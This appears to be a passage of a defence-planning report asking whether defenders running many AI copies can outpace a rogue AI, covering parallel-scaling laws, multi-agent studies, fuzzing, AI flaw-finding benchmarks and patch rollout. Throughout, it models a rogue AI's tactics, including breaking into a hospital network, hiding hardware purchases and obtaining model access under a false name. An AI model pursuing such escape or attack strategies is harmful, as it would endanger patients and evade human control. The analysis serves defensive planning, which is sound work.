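A rogue AI that expects a race should therefore put its few chips into speed. Dean counts each Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100s, so the rogue AI's 1,000 H100-equivalents are about five and a half of Epoch AI's racks. It could run 55,000 copies at 36 tokens a second, with 10,000 copies per rack, or 5,500 copies at 105 tokens a second, with 1,000 per rack. If it chose the faster setting and the defenders kept to the slower one, their lead in headcount would grow from 100-fold to 1,000-fold, but each of their workers would be about a third as fast as the rogue AI's. The smaller headcount might not matter to the rogue AI, since 5,500 copies are probably more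 than enough to break into one hospital.

To generate tokens faster, a rogue AI needs chips that are close together. If it split each layer across scattered servers with an assumed delay of 20 milliseconds between them, the 320 exchanges per token in Llama 3 70B would take more than six seconds. It could instead give each server a few whole layers. A large model would then fit, but each token would have to pass through the servers in turn, so it would arrive no sooner.

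The richer side can have both speed and more workers. Defenders could match all 5,500 of the rogue AI's fast copies with 1% of their chips and leave the other 99,000 chips running at the slower setting. With 10% of their chips, they would have ten fast copies for each of the rogue AI's. With the same hardware and model, the rogue AI can't get past the speed ceiling by rearranging its chips. Defenders can also buy Cerebras hardware openly, while the rogue AI would find it hard to hide an unexplained $24 million order. The rogue AI could gain speed by using a smaller model for simple steps, but so could the defenders. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* describes a smaller coding model that writes over 1,000 tokens a second.

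This reply seems right about the hardware, but it requires defenders to keep fast copies ready before an alarm and to let them act. When OpenAI's own systems fail, it already uses Ultrafast to read logs, suggest the next check and help prepare a fix, but its engineers remain responsible for judgment and deployment. If an engineer takes ten minutes to approve a fix, it still comes too late to stop the intruder in the hospital, even if a fast copy wrote it.

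Equal speed doesn't cancel a head start either. The hospital's intruder needs 80 seconds. If the defenders notice after 30, they have 50 seconds left, enough for 37,500 tokens at 750 a second, but following the trail takes 60,000. Since they can't buy a faster copy, they would need a shorter job. For example, they could be given permission to disconnect a suspicious machine before they understand what happened on it.

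## Why some jobs do not go faster with more workers

Most jobs are easier to divide among workers than following the intruder's trail through the hospital's network. But even a small share of steps that must wait for other steps can remove most of the benefit of having many workers.

### A fixed job

Amdahl (1967) disputed the popular idea that connecting many processors was the way to build much faster computers. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were for housekeeping, such as managing data, and this work appeared to be sequential. He thought designers might halve that share but would very probably never cut it to a third of its original level. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

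His paper contains no equations, but the formula now known as Amdahl's law follows from the same reasoning. Let s be the serial fraction, the share of a job that cannot be divided among workers, and count the time one worker would need for the whole job as 1. With N workers the serial part still takes s. The workers split the rest between them, so it takes (1 − s)/N. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

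speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)

If the serial fraction s is 0.05, a hundred workers finish 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.0095), or about 16.8, times as fast as one. A thousand finish 19.6 times as fast, and no number of workers can finish more than 20 times as fast, because the serial part alone takes a twentieth of the original time. For a hundred workers to finish 50 times as fast as one, the serial fraction would have to be about 1%.

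The formula compares a group with a single worker, while the headcount ratio R compares two groups, which makes the result worse for the defenders. Suppose both sides have a job with a serial fraction of 5%. If the rogue AI has one worker and the defenders have 100, the defenders finish 16.8 times as fast. If the rogue AI has 100 and the defenders have 10,000, R is still 100, but the defenders finish only 1.2 times as fast. At the slower setting described earlier, the rogue AI's chips run 55,000 copies and the defenders' chips run about 5.5 million. On a single job of this kind, both sides would be so close to the maximum speedup that the defenders' lead would be less than 0.1%.

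### A growing job

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speed-ups that Amdahl's formula seemed to rule out. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, a machine with 1,024 processors ran simulations of a beam under stress, surface waves and an unstable fluid 1,016 to 1,021 times as fast as a single processor would have. The simulations had serial fractions of 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of only about 110 to 200.

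Gustafson's explanation was that people rarely buy a bigger computer to finish the same calculation sooner. They run a more detailed simulation in the same time, and the extra detail is nearly all work that divides. If s′ is the share of time that the parallel machine spends on serial work, then

scaled speed-up = s′ + (1 − s′) × N

With s′ at 0.05, a hundred workers do 95 times as much as one. The two formulas are consistent because the same serial fraction describes a different job in each. One worker would need 95.05 hours to do what the hundred do in one, and only 0.05 of those hours would be serial. With that serial fraction, about 0.05%, Amdahl's formula also gives 95.

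Gustafson's law applies to patching a million programs, because each program is largely a separate job and defenders with more workers can patch more of them. Amdahl's law applies to stopping a single intrusion, because the amount of work is fixed and the aim is to finish it sooner.

Even with the million programs, adding workers speeds up the job only up to a point. Suppose, for illustration, that writing each fix takes a million tokens that must be generated one after another. At 36 tokens a second, each fix takes 7.7 hours. With 55,000 copies, the defenders would need 19 rounds, or about six days. With 5.5 million copies, they would finish in 7.7 hours, 19 times as fast with a hundred times as many workers. One million copies would finish just as soon, so the other 4.5 million are useful only if there are more programs to fix or each fix can be divided.

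### When extra workers get in the way

Neither formula charges anything for coordination. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, analyses one that does, which he calls the universal scalability law. In this report's notation,

relative output = N ÷ (1 + s(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

The term with s covers waiting in line for something only one worker can use at a time. The term with κ (kappa) covers the overhead of keeping workers consistent with one another. Each worker may need to exchange information with every other, so according to *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020), this overhead grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Output therefore peaks at √((1 − s)/κ) workers and falls after that. If κ is zero, the formula is Amdahl's law.

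An illustrative κ of one in ten thousand puts the peak at about 97 workers when s is 0.05. The table shows output relative to one worker under each rule, along with a fourth rule from economics:

| Workers | Gustafson, s′ = 0.05 | Amdahl, s = 0.05 | Gunther, s = 0.05, κ = 0.0001 | Exponent of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 95 | 16.8 | 14.4 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 19.6 | 6.6 | 32 |
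| 10,000 | 9,500 | 20.0 | 0.95 | 100 |

Under Gunther's law, ten workers get almost as much done as they would under Amdahl's, but ten thousand get less done than one worker alone. Small trials could easily miss coordination overhead that would ruin a large deployment.

κ depends on what the workers share. Gunther lists parallel text search and read-only queries as tasks that can scale ideally, and puts tasks in which many processors change the same data in the worst category. Reading a hospital's logs is close to the ideal case, but keeping one agreed record of which machines are clean is closer to the worst when hundreds of copies are changing those machines.

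Gunther compares the κ term to Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." The law comes from Fred Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. One reason the book gives is that debugging is sequential, so extra people may not help. New people also have to learn the project from those already working on it, and the number of pairs who might need to talk grows quickly, from 45 among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred. Brooks called the law an outrageous oversimplification.

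AI workers should avoid some of these delays. An operator can start a new copy with everything an existing copy has read, so the new copy doesn't need weeks of training. But once two copies start working separately, each learns things the other doesn't know, and they have to use tokens to share what they've learned.

The evidence from human programmers is mixed. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) covers 58 large open-source projects with more than 30,000 developers, and finds that output per developer falls strongly as teams grow. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) cites work by Murić and colleagues which found that output grew faster than the number of people among projects with fewer than 20 contributors. Both findings could be right if developers produce more when they have a few colleagues but lose output to coordination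 in large teams. However, measures of programmers' output are crude enough to produce such a disagreement by themselves.

Growth economists often assume a simpler rule for research, in which the output of N researchers working in parallel is proportional to N raised to a power below one, because some of them will duplicate each other's work. A hundred times as many researchers would produce 10 times as much if the exponent is 0.5, and about 32 times as much if it is 0.75.

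Under this rule, unlike Amdahl's, a given R produces the same effective lead however large both sides are. If the exponent is 0.5, R = 100 gives an effective lead of 10 whether the rogue AI has one worker or 55,000, and doubling that lead takes four times as many workers. The value 0.5 is only a convenient example, because the exponent for security work is unknown. It should be close to one for checking separate machines and much lower when every copy works on the same puzzle in the same way.

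### Problems that no division can shorten

Some problems are hard to divide because of their structure, however well the workers cooperate. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so the solver has to work through a long chain of deductions. More processors will finish a stack of easy puzzles sooner, but they won't speed up a hard puzzle, even if it takes the same total computation as the stack.

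The formal definition uses circuits. A circuit's width is how much it can do at once, and its depth is how many steps must happen in sequence. A problem is parallel if its circuit can stay shallow as the input grows, with depth limited by a power of the logarithm of the input's length, without an explosive increase in width. Otherwise it is inherently serial. Most computer scientists believe that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it.

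If that belief is right, predicting the behaviour of an arbitrary program is one such problem. To learn what a piece of malicious software does at its millionth step, defenders may have to run the first 999,999 steps in order, and a thousand more copies of their AI wouldn't speed that up.

Liu and colleagues limit their claims to the hardest cases of a problem, so a parallel method might still handle most of the cases that come up in practice. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and they suggest replacing a serial problem with a coarser one that takes fewer steps. Defenders often do something similar when they check whether a program contacts a known hostile server, which is much easier than working out what it would do in every circumstance.

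The theory also assumes that the whole input is available at the start. Investigators often have to wait for information as well as computation, and more or faster workers can't use reasoning to replace a record that nobody has collected.

### What happened when researchers split up AI agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled test of these ideas on AI agents. The test compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked alone and a final step joined their answers without checking them. In centralized teams, one agent assigned the work and reviewed the results. In decentralized teams, agents debated with each other. Hybrid teams combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. The test covered up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for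 260 combinations in all. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

| Tasks | Success rate of one agent | Best reported change with a team | Worst reported change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work, including security | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
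| Fixing reported software problems | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so the 81% gain in financial analysis means that success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. In these tasks, one agent could study company filings while another read news about regulation and a third looked at operations. In a Minecraft task, by contrast, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team spent much of its budget on messages about these three steps.

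Averaged over all tasks and teams, the effect was a loss of 0.3%, but individual results ranged so widely that the average is not very informative. The results for software and command-line work, the work closest to defence, come from only 20 tasks per combination. Their margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so the small gains and losses there could easily be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues also found that using a team of agents tended to stop improving results once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If that holds, better models will make teams less useful on any given task, though people will also give better models harder tasks. The threshold is uncertain because it depends on a statistical interaction between a single agent's success rate and the number of agents. That interaction was no longer statistically significant under a stricter test that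 accounted for the results coming from only six sets of tasks.

The researchers estimated from records of the agents' work that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams by a factor of 4.4. But the teams' task failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents.

The experiment fixed the total computation budget, so each member of a larger team had less to use. This is its biggest limitation for defenders with spare chips, because a defender with 100,000 chips could give every member a full budget. The budgets were also tiny, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial, while GPT-5 used at least 100,000 tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. Messages that overwhelm a three-step job might hardly matter in a long investigation.

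Even with larger budgets, coordination would still take extra turns. A single agent took about 7 turns per trial, compared with 28 for a centralized team and 44 for a hybrid one. Extending the trend to ten agents gives about 157 turns. In tests with one to nine agents, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while centralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five.

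*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar-looking optimum of about eight agents for building applications. Tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to that size, then rose, while total use kept increasing. This optimum is based on token use, so it doesn't show that teams of eight finished soonest or produced the best software. A defender in a hurry might accept less efficient token use if a larger team finished sooner.

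These experiments all used far fewer agents than the defenders' millions of copies. Their results are a reason to doubt that a thousand agents can usefully share one small task, but not that they can each do a separate one.

### A break-in, step by step

Responding to a break-in usually involves both kinds of work. Suppose a hospital with 2,000 computers sees a suspicious login on one of them, and people have already given the copies permission to act. The durations below are invented for illustration.

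| Step | One worker | 100 workers | Does it divide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the day's logs | 50 hours | 30 minutes | Yes, by machine |
| Trace the login back through four machines | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | No, each machine's records identify the next |
| Search every machine for the intruder's tools | 33 hours 20 minutes | 20 minutes | Yes, by machine |
| Ask a software supplier whether the login was its own | 2 hours | 2 hours | No, the supplier has to answer |
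| Restart three login servers in turn | 1 hour | 1 hour | No, the others have to keep running |
| Search every machine again | 33 hours 20 minutes | 20 minutes | Yes, by machine |
| Total | 120 hours 20 minutes | 4 hours 50 minutes | |

The steps that can't be divided among workers take 3 hours 40 minutes, about 3% of the time one worker would need for the whole job. As Amdahl's formula predicts, a hundred workers finish 25 times as fast as one, which cuts a five-day response to an afternoon. Adding another 9,900 workers would save at most 70 minutes more, because the steps that can't be divided would still take 3 hours 40 minutes.

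The defenders could save more time by changing the job. If they block the supplier's access without waiting for an answer, the original hundred workers finish in 2 hours 50 minutes, but the hospital loses a service it may need if the login was genuine. They could instead search the machines while waiting for the supplier, which saves 20 minutes without that risk.

Extra workers can sometimes save time by following every possible lead at once. Suppose each machine in the trace had received logins from ten others. Instead of waiting to learn which of the ten to examine, the defenders could examine all ten, and all the machines that had logged in to those. Covering every possible trail of four machines would take up to 1,111 workers (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000), but the trace would take 10 minutes instead of 40. Kim and colleagues suggest a similar design for urgent work, in which agents explore several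 branches at once and discard the wrong ones.

This uses a lot of compute to save half an hour, since each further machine in the trail multiplies the number of possibilities by ten. Within the hospital, though, the defenders would never need to examine more than 2,000 machines, and they have copies to spare. If the trail leads to the supplier's network, they can't examine the next machine until the supplier lets them in.

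## Finding software flaws with many workers

Duplicated findings can limit what extra workers add to a search for software flaws, even though the search looks like the easiest defensive job to divide because each copy can read a different program. A flaw counts once however many workers find it, so a hundred workers who all find the same ten flaws have achieved no more than one worker who finds them.

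### Fuzzing

Programmers automated part of this search long before AI models could read code. One method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs until one makes it fail. Google has run fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016, and by 2020 the fuzzers had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects.

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) used more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs to study how adding machines affects the search for flaws. They found that twice as many machines find the same flaws in half the time. For a set of 25 programs that each contained a known flaw, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours 40 minutes. But within a fixed time, each further flaw takes exponentially more machines. If the first extra flaw takes two machines,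 the next might take four and the one after that eight.

Böhme and Falk calculated the results for 512 machines by dividing timings from single machines, which assumes that every machine receives the others' discoveries instantly and without overhead. Real searches would do worse. In a small trial, 32 fuzzers that did not share their discoveries scaled little better than 32 that did not use what earlier inputs had revealed.

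### Why the next flaw costs more

Some flaws turn up in a large share of random inputs and others in almost none. If a fraction pᵢ of inputs triggers flaw i, then n inputs will find on average

flaws found = sum over all flaws of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose a program has six flaws. One input in 100,000 triggers the commonest, and each of the others is ten times as rare as the one before. A machine tries a million inputs a day. The table gives the chance of finding each flaw within a day:

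| Machines | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 billion | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 4.7 |

Each tenfold increase in machines finds one more flaw. But it also makes finding any particular rare flaw about ten times as likely, until the chance gets close to certainty. Böhme and Falk compare this to buying more lottery tickets.

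The number of machines needed grows exponentially because some flaws are much harder to find than others. If each of the six flaws had a 10% chance of being found in a day, ten times as many machines would raise each chance to 63%, and a hundred times as many would almost certainly find all six. Böhme and Falk infer from their results that real flaws vary widely in how hard they are to find, and this explanation fits their data well. Most of those data, though, measure how much of a program's code the fuzzer reached, which is easier to count than flaws.

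A hundredfold lead helps the defenders mainly by leaving the rogue AI little to find, even though in the example they find only two more flaws than it would. Suppose the defenders run 100 machines for a day and fix everything they find, and the rogue AI then runs the same fuzzer on one machine for a day. It would have found 1.7 flaws on average without the defenders' search, but now has about a 0.5% chance of finding any. This protection wears off if the defenders stop searching. A rogue AI that kept its one machine running for 100 days would have used as much machine time as they did, and would have about a 30% chance of finding something they had missed.

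Böhme and Falk give a larger example. Google's 25,000 machines find nothing new for a month, so it uses 2.5 million, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would then find at most five more in a month. (They put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines finds one at 15% or less, but five flaws per hundredfold increase works out at an average of 0.75 per doubling.)

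Switching to a different fuzzer changes the odds of finding every flaw at once, as security researchers mostly pointed out when they discussed the results with Böhme and Falk. One said that a fuzzer built around the format its target expects can reach more code with a fraction of the computing power. Another concluded that "fuzzing everything a little" works well, because the first few machines on a neglected program find most of the easy flaws. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, a study of human bug-finding teams, offers some support for this, reporting that its breadth-first method made teams more effective.

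### Many eyes

The best-known claim about how the number of people affects software security is Linus's law, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Eric Raymond proposed it in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* and named it after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. He argued that among enough testers and developers, almost every problem will be obvious to someone.

The usual objection is that people don't read the code even though they could. *Is open source security a myth* quotes a critic who asked about open-source code, "But is anyone reading it?" It also cites Ozment and Schechter's finding that flaws in the original code of OpenBSD, an operating system, had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, said of several damaging flaws that "the eyeballs weren't really looking", according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software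 Security* (2015).

Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure open source collaboration*, tested Raymond's claim on the core of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They compared its known vulnerabilities with records of who had changed which files, to see whether having more developers makes code more or less secure. Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, extended the work to the PHP programming language and the network tool Wireshark. In all three projects, files that six or more developers had changed were more likely to contain a vulnerability after release.

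This is evidence against a simple version of Raymond's claim, but it is weak evidence about searching for flaws. Developers who change a file can add flaws as well as notice them, and the files that many people change are probably complicated.

Bug bounties, which are rewards that organisations pay outsiders for reporting flaws, are a better test because the people involved only search for flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 bounty schemes on the platform HackerOne. The number of flaws found in a scheme grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a scheme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many finds.

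By contrast, individual researchers quickly became less likely to find further flaws. On the curve that Maillart and colleagues fitted, a researcher was about 70 times less likely to make a tenth find in a given scheme than a first. Across all the schemes together, the drop was only about elevenfold. Rewards for later finds rose enough to offset the drop across all the schemes, but not the drop within a single scheme. Maillart and colleagues suggest this is because each searcher has a particular mix of skills and habits of thought that exposes only some flaws, and can't easily change that mix after finding them.

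The exponent of 1.10 probably overstates how much adding researchers helps, because it comes from comparing different schemes, and a scheme with many easy flaws or generous rewards would attract more researchers in the first place. Maillart and colleagues also had no data on how long anyone searched. Some researchers may have stopped because a newer scheme offered easier money, and existing schemes did receive fewer reports in months when others launched. Still, the difference between one researcher's later finds and a newcomer's first ones seems too large to come only from researchers moving on.

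Maillart and colleagues advise organisations to recruit new people instead of trying to keep those who have already done well. They criticise Uber for using its scheme to pick out a small group of experts to hire, which treats researchers as substitutes when they are complements. Copies of one AI model seem to be close substitutes because they have the same training, though two runs on the same code can go in different directions, since a model chooses its words partly at random.

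### Repeating one model or mixing several

In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) measured how much those random differences help. They work at or with AISLE, which sells AI systems for finding flaws. Their test consists of 95 publicly known flaws that AISLE's system had found in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. They gave ten small, cheap models the files containing the flaws and had each model check them four times. An automated judge gave credit only when a model described the known flaw, with the same cause and effect.

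A single pass found on average 68% of what the same model found in four. When a model found a flaw at all, it missed it in at least one of the four passes 62% of the time. Repetition therefore helps, but the best results came from mixing models:

| Search | Flaws found, out of 95 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes of GPT-5.6 luna, the best single model | 65 | $128 |
| One pass from each of the four best models | 68 on average | not stated |
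| Twelve passes split among three cheap models | 70 | $66 |
| Forty passes, four from each of the ten models | 84 | not stated |

The mix of three cheap models cost about 94 cents per flaw, compared with $1.97 for GPT-5.6 luna.

Later passes mostly found the same flaws again. Extra passes added 12 to 20 flaws per model, so a single pass of GPT-5.6 luna must have found roughly 45 to 53. If every flaw had been equally easy to find, four passes finding 45 each would have found about 88 different flaws, but they found 65. As with fuzzing, some flaws were much harder to find than others. Every model found 21 of them, and there were 11 that no model found, even in forty passes. Nine of those 11 were in code written in C, an older programming language common in basic infrastructure.

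The difference between 65 and 68 is too small to rely on. With only 95 flaws, the margin of error on the 65 runs from about 56 to 73, and Simecek and colleagues chose the four best models after seeing their results. A more telling result is that replacing three of GPT-5.6 luna's four passes with one from each of the other three models didn't reduce the number of flaws found, and may have added a few, even though each of those models was weaker than luna over four passes. Simecek and colleagues also cite an earlier AISLE study in which repeating the strongest model cost about $41 to reach a chosen level of reliability, while a mix of cheap models reached it for less than $1.

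AISLE has a commercial interest in showing that a well-designed system matters more than an expensive model. Its test also favors cheap models, because they didn't have to work out which files to read and the set contained only flaws that an AI system had already found. Each real flaw also came with two or three other reports that somebody would have to check.

### Long searches with no hints

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) set a much harder task, called DeepBinary. They gave seven models 12 compiled components from the core of Windows, without the source code or any hint of where flaws might be. Each model worked on each component until it had written 3 million tokens, which took about a day on average. A flaw counted only if the reported crash happened again on a fresh machine and passed an automated review,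 which people corrected in a few cases.

| Model | Flaws from the first 2 million tokens per component | Flaws from the last million | Total | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 73 | 43 | 116 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | 14 | 56 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 24 | 1 | 25 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 | 2 | 19 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 8 | 15 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | 8 | 5 | 13 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 0 | 4 | $23 |

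The costs cover only the models' tokens, not the machines or the checking. They also don't account for the type of flaw. At Microsoft's reward rates for different types, DeepSeek's 19 flaws would be worth about $68,000 and Grok's 25 about $57,500.

Grok's search showed clearly diminishing returns. It found 18 new flaws with the first million tokens per component, 6 with the second and 1 with the third. GPT-6 Sol found 51, 22 and 43. If the rule from fuzzing applied, each doubling of the total budget would bring the same number of new flaws. The second million doubles the budget and the third adds a little over half a doubling, so with the third million Grok should have found three or four new flaws and Sol about 13.

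If each model's spending was spread evenly over the second and third budgets, the third cost roughly $1,400 for each model. Grok found one more flaw for that money, while Sol found 43 more, at about $33 each.

Nobody has explained Sol's late surge. In this comparison, each model searched each component only once, so part of the surge could be luck. But the same researchers also ran Sol repeatedly with three different disassemblers, tools that turn compiled programs back into something readable. With each one, it averaged 41 to 46 flaws in the first million tokens. In the second million, it averaged 24 with one tool, 39 with another and 46 with the third. These differences are uncertain because two of the 12 components account for most of them, but they suggest a search needn't slow down on any fixed schedule. An AI model that has spent hours learning how a component works may find later flaws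 more easily, whereas in the fuzzing model every flaw stays as hard to find as it was at the start.

Model quality can outweigh a very large difference in effort. If Grok kept finding six more flaws each time its budget doubled, it would need about 50 times the tokens to reach the 51 flaws that Sol found in its first million tokens per component. It would probably need even more, because it found so little at the end. Defenders with a hundred times as many workers as the rogue AI could lose most of their advantage in finding flaws if they ran a model like Grok and the rogue AI ran one like Sol.

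### Looking without seeing

Zemlin's excuse doesn't apply to these models, because they were looking. The flaws lay in 154 functions (small units of code within a program), and each model opened between 47% and 89% of them. Across all the searches, the number of functions a model read had practically no correlation with the number of flaws it found. GLM found one flaw after writing about 600,000 tokens. The six other models had all opened the function containing it within their first 58,000 tokens, but none reported the flaw.

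Models often read a flawed function without reporting a flaw in it. To see which finds were new to Microsoft as well as to the models, Kim, Lee and colleagues tested them on a version of Windows released nine months later. For 77 of the 110 finds that still caused a crash there, another model had already read the function by the same point in its own search but never reported a flaw in it.

These 110 finds came to 70 different flaws, and only 16 of the 70 appeared in more than one model's results. This seems to strongly support mixing models. Sol found at most 46 of the 70, so the other six models added at least 24.

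The other six models cost about $21,700 between them, or roughly $900 for each flaw they found that Sol had missed. The further runs of Sol, most of them with different disassemblers, cost $27,500 and added 76 unfixed flaws that none of the seven models had found in the main comparison, at about $360 each. Fifty-eight of the 76 turned up in only one run, so a single run of Sol evidently came nowhere near finding everything Sol could find. Running the best model again was a better use of money than adding the other six.

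The two studies are easier to reconcile if the benefit of using different models is weighed against the loss in ability and the added expense. AISLE's best models were close in ability, so replacing one with another sacrificed little and changed which flaws were missed. In DeepBinary, Sol was so far ahead that most of the alternatives were poor value. DeepSeek was the exception. Its whole search cost $208, so it would have been worth adding even if it had found only one or two unfixed flaws that Sol missed. Changing the tools also gave Sol's copies some variety, so the extra runs were more than repetition.

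Neither more runs nor more models came close to finding every flaw. Between January and September 2026, Microsoft fixed 228 flaws present in the version of Windows the models had searched. The seven models in the main comparison found only 58 of them.

### Where extra copies are worth most

At the slower setting, the rogue AI in the running example has 55,000 copies and the defenders have 5.5 million. A copy writing 36 tokens a second takes 23 hours to write 3 million tokens, so each copy could do roughly one DeepBinary-sized search a day. The rogue AI could search each of the 12 Windows components more than 4,500 times a day. If the defenders put all their copies on the same 12 components, they would search each one a hundred times as often, and most of those searches would find flaws that earlier searches had already found.

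The defenders' lead helps them much more if they spread out. With one search per program, they could cover 5.5 million programs in a day and the rogue AI 55,000. Programs that nobody has examined before still have their easy flaws, so another copy is most likely to find something new there, and a hundred times as many workers come closest to accomplishing a hundred times as much.

When a program is important enough to search many times, each new worker should differ from the previous ones as much as possible without being much worse at finding flaws. It could run another good model, or the same model with different tools. Repeating the same search is still useful with a strong model, but copies with the same training miss many of the same flaws, so the thousandth identical pass will find very little that is new.

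If the rogue AI runs the same model as the defenders, it shares those blind spots. Its copies will tend to find the same flaws as the defenders' copies, which security researchers call a bug collision, and the defenders can protect themselves by finding and fixing those flaws first. A rogue AI running a different model is more dangerous in this respect, because it may easily find a flaw that all 5.5 million of the defenders' copies miss. Defenders can reduce that risk by paying several companies for access to their best models. The rogue AI may be limited to its own model and those that anyone can download, unless it buys access under a false name.

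## Getting flaws fixed and the fixes installed

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the affected machines run a corrected version of the program. Suppose one of the defenders' AI copies finds a flaw in software that hospitals use to store X-ray images. The software's maker has to confirm the flaw, then write, test and release a fix, and every hospital has to install it. AI workers can help with all five steps, but much more with some than others.

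### From report to repair

An AI worker confirms a reported flaw by starting a clean machine, running the input that supposedly causes the crash, and checking whether an outsider could send that input. Each report can be checked separately, so many AI workers can share the work. There is a lot to check, since AISLE's test produced two or three other reports for every real flaw. But someone at the software's maker still has to accept the result, and small open-source projects have few people to do that. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of two bug-reporting programmes to backlogs of reports. One was for cURL, a common tool for transferring data, and the other was at HackerOne.

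Writing the fix can take less than an hour. In August 2025, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' AI systems searched open-source programs for flaws and repaired them, all without human help. They found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a fix. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced fixes for 11.

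The organisers checked that the input that had triggered the flaw no longer did, and that the program still worked. A wrong fix can pass both checks if it fails to block a slightly different input or breaks a feature that no test covers, so the number of correct fixes could be lower than 43. Software makers have since used AI on their own products. Mozilla's engineers built a system around Anthropic's models that found and fixed 271 bugs for a single release of Firefox, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). An error rate can't be calculated from a count of released fixes, because the count leaves out any that the engineers rejected.

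Testing can be split among many workers until it needs something that nobody can copy. A thousand workers can run a thousand tests on virtual machines, but the image store may also have to be tested with a particular scanner, and the software's maker may own only two. Checking that the program keeps running for a week takes a week, however many workers there are. Each hospital then has to test the update with its own combination of software, which the maker has probably never seen. In Forlini (2026), *'A failure of implementation'*, the software executive Amit Shah says that an AI system which finds a vulnerability in seconds "may not know what else breaks when you fix it".

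When a fix is released depends mostly on the software maker's schedule. Microsoft releases most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, so a fix that misses one date usually waits for the next. If the flaw is in a component that other companies have built into their products, each of those companies must release its own update. AI workers can prepare the update packages, but the software makers have to decide to release them more often.

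Installation is the hardest step to speed up with more workers. One copy of an AI can send a command to ten thousand machines almost as easily as to one, but many updates take effect only after a restart. A hospital can't restart its image store in the middle of an operation, so its staff wait for a maintenance window, an agreed period when the system may be down. Hotpatches are updates that change a program while it runs, but even customers who use them sometimes have to restart. Users of one edition of Windows Server had to in November 2026, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、2026年11月の月例更新* (2026). Old equipment may be unable to run the corrected version, and some owners never update.

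### The slowest step sets the pace

Fixing a single flaw and installing the fix takes as long as all the steps added together. When new flaws arrive every day, the slowest step, the one that can handle the fewest flaws per day, limits how many fixes get installed. Speeding up an earlier step only lengthens the queue in front of the slowest one.

Suppose a group of hospitals and its software suppliers can handle the following numbers of flaws. The figures are invented and leave out the release schedule.

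| Step | Flaws per day | Flaws per day with 100 times as many AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Find | 10 | 1,000 |
| Confirm | 20 | 2,000 |
| Write a fix | 15 | 1,500 |
| Test | 12 | 60 |
| Install | 11 | 11 |

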